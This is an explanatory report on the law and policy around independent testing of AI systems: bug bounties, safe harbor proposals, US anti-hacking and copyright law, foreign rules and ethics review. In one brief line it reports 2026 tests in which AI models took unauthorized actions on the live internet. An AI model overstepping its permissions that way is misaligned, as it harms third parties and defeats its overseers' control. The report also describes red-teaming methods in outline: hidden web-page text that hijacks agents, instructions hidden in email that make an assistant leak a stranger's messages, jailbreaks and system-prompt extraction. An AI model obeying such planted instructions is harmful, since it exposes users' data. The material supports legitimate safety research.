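OpenAI divides its programs similarly. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or facts easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. Its separate security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to the news site DIGIT.

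OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it could exclude a serious flaw. For example, if hidden text on a popular web page hijacks 5% of the AI agents that read it, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker would hijack 500 agents with a method too unreliable to qualify for the program.

OpenAI also pays testers to report dangerous jailbreaks privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made a temporary program permanent. Testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

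Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced Google's bounty for generative AI in October 2023, in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. When Piao and colleagues examined Google's policies, the company also had a separate channel for reporting abuse risks and explained how it assessed a problem's impact and probability. Meta also accepted reports about AI, but it excluded results that researchers could not reproduce consistently and listed circumstances in which it would reduce a reward.

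A company may accept vulnerability reports without permitting the tests that produce them. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, notes that company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

A few companies have used their terms to discourage research on a particular subject. Longpre and colleagues gave two examples in 2024 that would worry copyright researchers. Meta's license for Llama 2 withdrew access from anyone who used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You." An artist who generates copies of film stills to prove that a model can produce them might reasonably wonder whether that warning applies.

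Researchers also had few ways to challenge a ban. Of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues compared, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for outside evaluation of AI. That same month, Longpre and colleagues published detailed wording for one. Under their proposal, companies would voluntarily promise not to sue researchers (a *legal safe harbor*) and not to penalize their accounts (a *technical safe harbor*).

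Under the legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under US anti-hacking law. It would give up copyright claims against researchers for getting around its technical protections, and waive any terms that prohibited the research. If someone else took a researcher to court, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbor deals with the more immediate danger that a researcher will lose her account. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and could not restrict a study because the results might hurt the company's interests. It would offer independent and timely review of research proposals. Suspended researchers could appeal through an open process, and the company would reinstate them if it found they had acted in good faith.

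In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had placed in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed another person's data, they would have to stop testing, report it at once, and delete their copies of the data.

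A company's promise not to sue would not fully protect researchers, because the company could still close their accounts. Bans also affect honest researchers more than determined abusers, because a researcher who respects the rules has to stop, while a criminal can try to open another account under a false name.

Companies would need a way to tell the two apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers. Each organization would be responsible for the people it admitted and would receive its own access keys, so that the company could trace any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who studied Meta's social media data. A company that did not want to share control over access could choose the researchers itself, as long as it published its criteria, answered applicants by a deadline and gave reasons for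 its decisions.

The proposal would also protect research on more kinds of flaws. In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some had safe harbors, but these were mostly limited to traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Longpre and colleagues wanted to cover any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and hateful or misleading output. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the same case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not yet people who study AI safety.

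After reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," although they found the scope somewhat ambiguous. A 2024 version of OpenAI's bounty rules promised protection for research on model issues but paid for it only in very limited cases. This answers the worry about endless variations, because a company can promise not to punish a kind of research without paying for it.

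Anthropic has kept tighter control. It promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its bounty policy, but reserves the "sole determination" of whether a researcher qualifies. Longpre and colleagues considered removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, since they let a company judge researchers whose findings may embarrass it. Anthropic does presume good faith if a researcher follows a list of rules, but the presumption helps less with jailbreaks, which the policy leaves out of scope. An older disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." The bounty's safe harbor also covers only legal action and does not mention account suspensions.

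### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, intended as a standard that companies can adopt instead of writing their own (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them over authorized work.

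HackerOne designed the promise to cover tests for unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, so it can apply to jailbreaks. Under its guidelines, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to common practice among security researchers. Once the protection applies to a piece of research, the company may withdraw it only if there is clear evidence of bad faith.

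| | Covers jailbreaks | Waives the company's own terms | Protects accounts from suspension | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Yes, for the research | Yes | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes | In part | Not stated | Both sides, using common practice |
| Anthropic's public bounty (May 2026) | Out of scope | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |

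HackerOne's framework is closer to the legal half of the 2024 proposal than to the technical half. An exemption from the terms of service would remove a company's grounds for banning a researcher, but an automated system could still suspend her, and the framework does not guarantee an appeal. A company could also adopt the framework and display the safe harbor badge while leaving its chatbot out of scope, so a researcher should check both the badge and the list of products in scope before she starts.

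It is unclear whether any large AI developer has adopted the framework. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework, and no major developer appears to have announced joining. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programs, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Anthropic runs its bounties on the platform, and the AI safe harbor field is blank in the record of its May 2026 policy. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic has not adopted it, because other fields in the record are blank too.

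CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* described OpenAI and Anthropic as tightly controlling outside research. OpenAI, for instance, selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions work from them, sometimes as little as five to ten hours a year. CyberScoop reported that neither company had responded to requests for comment.

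### Europe's code of practice

The European Union has given outside evaluators a more formal role. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations.

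The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Any protection the code gives evaluators therefore depends partly on whose model they test.

An appendix to the chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The requirement creates work for evaluators whom companies appoint, but it does little for the student, who chose and tested her own target without asking anyone.

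Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, asked for later versions of the code to include more detailed guidance on outside evaluation before and after release, including "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators." The code's drafters also considered the legal protection of whistleblowers inside companies inadequate. They recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to communicate anonymously.

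### Would offenders claim to be researchers?

One objection to a safe harbor is that anyone caught abusing a model would claim to have been testing it. Some attackers already pose as students or researchers to get past a chatbot's refusals, and they could make the same claim to the company's lawyers.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they are. Anyone seeking protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. Someone who had sold a jailbreak, used it to harass people or copied customers' data would not qualify. The argument comes from an earlier proposal to protect research on social media platforms, which concluded that a safe harbor of this kind would not enable more malicious use than having no safe harbor.

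This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because a court or company would have time to look at the evidence, such as whether the person reported the flaw, how soon she reported it and what she did with the results. An abuser could send a report as cover, but that would give the developer a chance to block the attack. The abuser would also gain little from a false claim, because the promise would not stop a criminal prosecution.

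Conduct is harder to judge when the information a test produces is dangerous. A researcher who comes across a stranger's bank records can delete them, but someone who has read instructions for making a weapon cannot unlearn them, and may have obtained them by behaving exactly as a researcher would. A company could reasonably require prior approval for tests that might produce such information, and offer its general safe harbor for other tests.

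The technical safe harbor is more open to abuse, since a company has to decide about many accounts quickly and with little evidence. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, 20 of which belong to researchers, and everyone appeals. If reviewers recognize 90% of the researchers and are fooled by 5% of the abusers, they will reinstate 18 researchers and 49 abusers. These figures are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever abusers greatly outnumber researchers and have nothing to lose by appealing.

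Better evidence would improve the result. If the company considered appeals only from people who had reported a flaw before their suspension, and one abuser in 200 had done so, at most five abusers would get their accounts back. This rule would also exclude a researcher who lost her account while she was still confirming her result. A short registration before testing would solve that problem by giving her evidence to cite in an appeal. Longpre and colleagues sketched a process that combines registration with appeals.

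Reinstatement also does not have to restore unlimited access. A company could let a researcher continue under closer monitoring, or restrict her to the subject of her study. An occasional mistaken reinstatement would then do little harm compared with exempting an account from safeguards altogether.

### What a company cannot promise

A company can waive only its own right to sue. The software hosting company GitHub states this limit unusually clearly in the safe harbor for its bug bounty. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith research, and not to notify law enforcement about it. But it warns that it cannot bind third parties, and that it will not defend researchers or cover their costs if someone else takes action against them.

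The distinction matters because many AI products involve several companies. If the student tests Claude through Cursor, a promise from Anthropic does not bind Cursor, and HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Piao and colleagues recommended that companies building on another developer's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers which models they use and where to report flaws in them. That would help the student find the right company, but she would still need permission from both Anthropic and Cursor.

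Even if the developer promises not to sue her, the publisher of the novels might object to the copies she produced as evidence. The developer could confirm that she had followed its rules, which might help show her motives, but it could not settle a copyright claim on the publisher's behalf.

Prosecutors also remain free to act whatever a company promises. The US Justice Department has its own policy on good-faith security research, which a company's promise cannot extend or replace. Longpre and colleagues intended their legal safe harbor to cover only civil liability. For tests that may themselves be crimes, such as making a model produce certain images, they wanted government guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection.

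A company may not be able to keep a researcher's identity secret either. GitHub promises not to give her name to an affected third party without her written permission, and to share anonymous details only after that party agrees in writing not to take legal action. But a court could order GitHub to disclose more than these promises allow.

Companies can also change their policies. Anthropic reserves the right to alter its bounty policy at any time, although flaws already disclosed remain under the earlier version. A researcher who is still testing when the policy changes has no such assurance, so she should keep a dated copy of the rules and report what she has found before relying on them further.

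## When can testing an AI system break the law?

Jailbreaking a commercial chatbot from an ordinary account usually breaches the developer's terms of use, but it probably does not violate US laws against hacking or breaking digital locks. The legal risk rises sharply if the researcher accesses other people's data, continues after the developer has told her to stop, or produces sexual images of children. Much of this is prediction, because most of the relevant laws date from the 1980s and 1990s and judges have had few chances to apply them to a program that people can attack by talking to it.

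Suppose the student who made a chatbot recite novels opened one account in her own name, paid the normal price, typed prompts that the company's terms forbid, and kept the results.

### Breach of contract

The student accepted the terms when she opened her account, so if they prohibit jailbreaking, she broke them. It is much less clear what the developer could win in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that users regularly broke such terms, but that developers had only suspended some accounts and none had yet sued for money or an order to stop.

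Henderson and Lemley think the companies had good reason to hold back. A license normally has force because the company owns something the user would otherwise have no right to copy. AI developers probably have no copyright in what their models write, and perhaps none in the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright law doesn't protect. Others are more willing, so the result could depend on where the developer sues.

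This argument would help the student most against limits on what she does with the chatbot's answers, such as a ban on using them to train a competing model. It would help less against a ban on jailbreaking, because that term concerns her conduct on the company's computers, and a court could enforce it without treating the answers as anyone's property.

The developer would still have to show how much the breach cost it. The student paid for her queries, and a company can't easily estimate the financial loss from an accurate but embarrassing finding. The developer might prefer a court order telling her to stop, but it can close her account without one.

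The terms also bind only the people who accepted them. If the student publishes her transcripts, another researcher can analyze them without accepting the terms.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than let companies do so in their own terms of use, partly because those terms discourage good-faith research. They acknowledge that this would leave developers with fewer tools against real misuse.

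### The US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. A company can also sue under the Act, but usually only if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. The Act does not define "authorization," and for years some prosecutors and companies argued that people lost their authorization by breaking a website's terms.

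The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a license plate in exchange for money, which his department's rules prohibited. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database whatever his motive. To exceed authorized access, a person has to enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file, folder or database. The Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

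The student's account gave her authorized access to the chatbot. The developer's best argument would be that the chatbot's refusal was a second barrier to access, and that she bypassed it to obtain text she was not entitled to. But a refusal does not close off any part of the computer. The model processes her prompt the same way as any other customer's, and it may later answer a question it previously refused. Henderson and Lemley expect the Act to offer developers only "limited recourse."

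Developers may still call such tests hacking. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked its products. The newspaper had done much the same as the student by getting a model to reproduce its articles. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the hacking allegations as vague.

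A test that exposes other people's data could be much riskier. If a researcher hides instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send her a stranger's messages, she has obtained data that was clearly off limits to her. She can avoid this by setting up two accounts of her own and attacking one from the other, though she would still be breaking any term of service against prompt injection.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban also has a weaker defense than she had before it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The court said that breaking the terms of use would not have been enough on its own. The researcher's defense is weaker even though the decision came before *Van Buren* and an automated suspension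 is a less clear warning than a lawyer's letter.

Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research, and breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself justify charges. But the policy defines this research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability." Research on a prompt injection that steals email fits that definition, while a study of whether a chatbot recites novels, or gives women worse advice than men, may not. Researchers whose tests look less like hacking therefore have a weaker claim to the policy's protection, although they are also less likely to need it.

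The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws, or stop companies from suing. It also gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, as disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, notes in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The department could change the policy without asking Congress.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

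Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The classic example is the encryption on films. Copyright also protects software, so the ban can apply to researchers who bypass such a measure to study a program.

Researchers worry about it because the damages could be large. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of 300 successful jailbreaks counted as a separate act, the student could owe between $60,000 and $750,000.

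Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from the ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. AI researchers were unsure whether it or the Justice Department's policy covered tests for bias and other problems that have little to do with security.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, asked the Office to extend it to research into other harmful output. The proposed exemption was then broadened to cover "AI trustworthiness research." A group of academics supported it, including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who had also called for a safe harbor. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner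 wrote to the Office to stress the value of such research.

An app industry association, a coalition of copyright owners, and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the exemption. Because manufacturers were building AI into disc players, the licensing organizations feared that people could use the exemption to break the locks on films. They and the copyright owners also argued that companies' terms of use, not section 1201, were stopping the researchers.

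The Register agreed with that last point and recommended refusing the exemption. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on her recommendations on October 28, 2024.

The Register called the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. But the supporters had to prove that section 1201 was preventing it, and she found that they had not. The researchers were testing online services whose owners could shut them out regardless of section 1201. She also concluded that most of the techniques they described were probably not circumvention.

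| What the researcher does | Circumvention, in the Register's view? | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks a login system | It could be | A login lets people in only if they supply a password or key |
| Opens a new account after a ban | No | The researcher uses valid login details, even if she breaks the terms |
| Spaces out her requests to stay under a usage limit | No | This complies with the limit |
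| Changes her internet address to avoid a usage limit | Probably not | The limit does not control access to the software |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not | The safeguards process it like any other prompt |
| Retrains a model so that it refuses less | Probably not | Harmless retraining can also weaken a model's safety training |

Her reasoning on jailbreaks depends on the wording of the law, which counts a measure as a lock only if it requires the user to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access. A password system meets this test, but a chatbot's safeguards do not, because people can get answers with an almost infinite variety of prompts and need no key. The Register reached the same conclusion about input and output filters, hidden instructions that guide a model, and training that teaches it to refuse. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of these safeguards, but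 it does not disable them.

The jailbreak most like picking a lock adds a string of apparently random text to a request. The Register suggested that even this might affect the safeguard no more than a cleverly worded question does.

The Register of Copyrights does not consider opening a new account after a ban to be circumvention under section 1201, though she added that she was not approving of the practice. The new account could still help a company argue that the researcher had no authorization under the anti-hacking law, so researchers have to consider each law separately.

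### Was fear of the law stopping research?

The supporters had evidence that companies obstructed research but could not connect the obstruction to section 1201. One team left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated attempts led to suspensions. The Register accepted that the suspensions had limited the study but found no sign that the team would have evaded them if section 1201 had not existed.

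She reached a similar conclusion about the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned. He had opened more accounts and finished the project, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. She also quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions, which suggested that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem.

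The Register wanted concrete examples of research that people had avoided or abandoned because of section 1201, even if nobody had been sued or sent a threatening letter. The supporters gave her none. Her request was reasonable, but such examples are hard to collect, because a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice does not publish a paper about it and may not want to tell a government office which company she had planned to test.

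The Register had to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA sided with the researchers and supported the exemption, though it doubted that several of the techniques fell under section 1201. It argued that the uncertainty itself burdened important research. If the Register refused the exemption because the techniques were lawful under section 1201, NTIA wanted her to say so explicitly.

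The two offices disagreed about whether using a jailbreak to make a chatbot reveal its *system prompt*, a set of instructions that developers often provide and users do not see, would be circumvention. NTIA thought it would be, because the developer had trained the model to keep the prompt secret. The Register thought it probably would not be. A researcher who extracts system prompts therefore takes a somewhat greater legal risk than one who gets a chatbot to produce rude text.

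NTIA also suggested reading the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to cover some of this work, since biased or infringing output might count as a security flaw. The Register declined, writing that nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption and that it applies only to devices that a researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test. The student has not acquired the developer's servers and does not have permission to jailbreak the model that runs on them.

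The Register did not address whether the chatbot's refusal was also a lock on the copyrighted novel that the student reached. A publisher might argue that it was, but the law protects only measures that work with the copyright owner's authority, and a developer that trained its model on the novel without permission would not seem to have that authority. The publisher could still sue the student for copying the text, and she would have to defend the copies as fair use.

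The decision gave researchers a helpful official opinion but no legal protection. An exemption would have lifted the ban for three years, but a judge does not have to accept the Register's view of what counts as circumvention. She also based that view on what she called a thin record. However, she warned that granting the exemption could imply that similar research without one was illegal. Companies could have used that implication against anyone whose work fell just outside the exemption's wording.

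### The 2027 cycle

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which she will consider afresh. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

On October 28, 2026, the Office grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, and opponents by February 22, 2027. The last replies are due on March 22, and any new exemption would take effect in October 2027.

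The 2024 decision suggests that a successful case for an AI research exemption would need examples of projects in which section 1201 was the main obstacle. Supporters could look for tests of a model inside a phone or robot that the researcher owns. The manufacturer might have locked the software with encryption, and the researcher might not need an account that the company can close. Nobody gave the Register an example of such research in 2024.

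### Sexual images of children

Good intentions protect a researcher least when she tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of a real child, and it has no general exception for research. Prosecutors have to prove that she knew what she had, so the offense is not quite strict liability, though people often call it that.

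The law provides a narrow defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. A normal study would fail all of these conditions, because to measure how often a safeguard fails, a researcher needs many attempts, a record of the results and preferably a second person to check them.

The tester also cannot know in advance that she will be legally safe, because the test is meant to find out whether the model will refuse to produce illegal images. Even if it refuses every request and she ends up with no such images, deliberately trying to produce them could itself be a crime.

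To address this problem, the UK government proposed in November 2025 to let authorized testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organizations, check whether models can generate this material. Testers without authorization would still be subject to the ordinary law.

### Britain and China

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to try to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence for this basic offense is two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone suffered harm, and the Act has no defense for good-faith research.

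Under the Act, access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent from whoever is entitled to control that access. A prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to ordinary conversation with its chatbot but not to jailbreaking. The student could reply that the developer agreed to let her send prompts and receive answers, and that she did nothing else. British courts do not have to follow *Van Buren*, so she could be less sure than in the United States that breaking the terms would not by itself make her access unauthorized.

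Security professionals have campaigned for years for a legal defense. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. If it defined vulnerabilities as only conventional security flaws, it would not help the student, who may also fall outside the US charging policy.

China regulates what people do with a vulnerability after they find it. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the company has a fix, unless they first consult the company and the authorities. They also may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made to exploit it. When they publish, they must include ways to fix or prevent the problem.

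The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organizations or individuals, except the company that makes the product. This would hinder the disclosure of jailbreaks, which often need to be reported to several developers at once. If a researcher in Shanghai found a prompt that worked on several American chatbots, she could tell each developer about its own product, but she could not safely send one report to an American clearinghouse and ask it to warn them all.

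It is unclear whether the Chinese rules cover jailbreaks. They apply to vulnerabilities in "network products" and were written with conventional hardware and software in mind. A prompt injection that steals data fits that category more easily than a prompt that makes a chatbot recite a novel. A cautious researcher might follow the rules in both cases, because the government would have a large say in how to interpret them.

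### Laws that act on the developer

Some laws can affect researchers even though they are written for AI developers. In August 2026, disclose.io examined ten AI bills in seven US states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require large developers to do things such as publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. They don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also don't include a safe harbor for security researchers who use an advanced model in their work.

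disclose.io's concern is that developers will respond by blocking more legitimate requests. Most of the bills name cyberattacks among the risks that a developer must plan for. Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model," and does not distinguish a criminal from a tester who has the system owner's permission. Developers may not be able to distinguish them either. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges that a researcher and an attacker can use a model in ways that look the same. A developer that has to show regulators how it prevents cyberattacks may therefore decide to refuse both.

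disclose.io presents this effect on researchers as an inference. No bill orders a developer to filter prompts, and the bills concern only disasters, which most of them define as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers were also refusing many requests related to hacking before legislators drafted the bills. If a chatbot refuses to help a security researcher next year, it will be hard to tell whether a state law had anything to do with it.

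Connecticut's law has the most careful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or goes beyond what the owner allowed, so a test done with permission is not a cyberattack. disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition. It also wants each law to state that developers do not have to restrict or monitor good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test.

These changes would mainly help people who use AI to test something else, such as a client's network. They would do little for the student, because she is testing the model itself without its developer's permission. The bills are also unlikely to affect her much, because they concern catastrophic harm and a model reciting a novel doesn't cause any. The bills matter more to a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, because a cautious developer would block the prompts the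 researcher needs.

A federal order had a more immediate effect in June 2026, after the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that the company needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone.

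The order's wording covered every foreign researcher, though it did not mention researchers specifically. The shutdown would also have interrupted Americans' tests. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Lawfare later reported that both models became available again on July 1.

The legal theory behind the order could affect research for longer than the shutdown did. The Commerce Department advised companies, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. It has now treated remote access to a model as an export. If it applied that view to other models, a developer might need a license to let a foreign doctoral student at an American university test its model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to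 overturn the order, arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

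## Should studies or researchers be approved in advance?

Most tests of AI systems need no approval in advance. But someone other than the researcher should check the plan first if a test could damage other people's systems while it runs, or could produce knowledge as dangerous as instructions for a weapon. Vetting the researcher is not a substitute for checking the plan. In 2026 a leading developer, its testing partner and a government institute, all with credentials, were all involved in tests in which AI models took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

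Reviewers can approve a study by judging its plan, including the system it targets and the precautions, or approve a researcher by judging whether she is competent and trustworthy enough to have access. The United States uses both approaches in biology. A university committee may have to review an experiment that could make a virus more dangerous, and anyone who wants to work with anthrax bacteria must pass an FBI security check. AI vulnerability research has little of either kind of approval so far.

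### Why university ethics boards rarely have a say

Ethics boards at American universities apply a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with that person, or identifiable private information. The student who made a chatbot recite novels obtained neither. If she asked her board, it would probably reply that her project was not human subjects research and review it no further.

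A small change to the project could make it subject to board review again. If the chatbot reproduced private messages from its training data, the student would be collecting identifiable private information. If she recruited volunteers to try her jailbreak, the board would review how she treated them. Even then, it would not consider what criminals might do with the jailbreak, because under the Common Rule boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study.

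Boards may also misjudge the risks they are supposed to consider. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) warned that boards with little technical expertise could mistake a risky computer study for a safe one, then exempt it or review it quickly without the full committee. Independent testers and hobbyists usually have no board to ask.

### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report*, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethics of medical and behavioral research to computer security. It keeps the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis of the Common Rule, and adds a fourth on law and the public interest. The last column of this table applies all four principles to AI.

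| Principle | What it requires | In a test of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Seek informed consent, and respect people who are affected without being subjects | Attack your own accounts, not a stranger's inbox |
| Beneficence | Weigh probable harms against benefits, and reduce the harms | Isolate a model that may attack other computers |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly, and do not choose targets for convenience | Do not pick volunteer projects because they are easy to reach |
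| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for your actions | Report accidents as well as findings |

The most useful change would be to base the need for review on whether a study could harm people, including those who don't take part in it, as Dittrich and colleagues proposed. Their examples included malicious software on strangers' computers and medical devices inside patients. An AI agent that can send email or spend money could also harm people outside the study.

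Under this approach, a researcher first lists everyone the study could affect, including malicious readers of the eventual paper. She then plans for the worst case, for instance by listing people to notify if something goes wrong. Some risk is acceptable. For example, a researcher who runs live malware might accidentally infect other computers despite several layers of protection. Dittrich and colleagues would weigh that risk against the infections users already face every day and the value of understanding the malware.

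The principles suit AI vulnerability research well, but *The Menlo Report* doesn't recommend a particular way to enforce them. Without enforcement, the person who wants to run a study is usually the one who weighs its risks.

### What conferences check

Researchers need conferences to publish their work, so conferences have some power to enforce ethical rules. In their recent calls for papers, two security conferences (USENIX Security and IEEE S&P) and two machine learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) use that power differently.

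| Conference | What authors must state | Who reviews it | What can lead to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | In a required appendix, whom the work could affect, the possible harms, and why the team went ahead | Reviewers, who can refer a paper to an ethics committee | A missing appendix, or unethical research even if a university board approved it |
| IEEE S&P | Whether ethics boards approved or waived research on people, and how the team is handling any vulnerability it found | Reviewers, then a research ethics committee | Serious ethical or legal concerns |
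| NeurIPS | On a checklist, whether the work follows the conference's code of ethics, what harm it could do, and what safeguards cover risky models or data | Reviewers, who can call in ethics reviewers | A missing checklist, or a serious breach of the code |
| ICML | In an impact statement, the work's ethical aspects and consequences for society | Reviewers, who can call in ethics reviewers | Serious ethical concerns |

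The security conferences focus more on authors' conduct. IEEE S&P considers 45 to 90 days' notice to a vendor before publication consistent with an author's duties, and accepts longer delays only in exceptional cases. ICML, by contrast, lets authors use a standard sentence stating that no consequence of their work needs highlighting. That sentence would be a poor choice for a paper on jailbreaks, since a reviewer could still flag the paper.

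Conference review comes after the experiment, so it cannot stop a harmful one. It may not keep an attack secret either, because many authors post their papers online before a conference decides. It works mainly because researchers anticipate it. A doctoral student who knows she will have to list the people her experiment could hurt has a reason to think about them while she can still change the design.

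Stanford University required researchers seeking money from one of its AI grant programs to describe the risks their projects posed to society, and a panel could request changes before the university released the funds. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their design. Their answers show that a university can review projects that don't involve human subjects and sometimes improve them, although they don't show that the changes prevented any harm.

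### The Linux experiment

In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could get vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system, by disguising them as small repairs. Using false names, they emailed a few flawed patches to the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They planned to reveal each flaw before it entered the code, and said that none of the flaws did.

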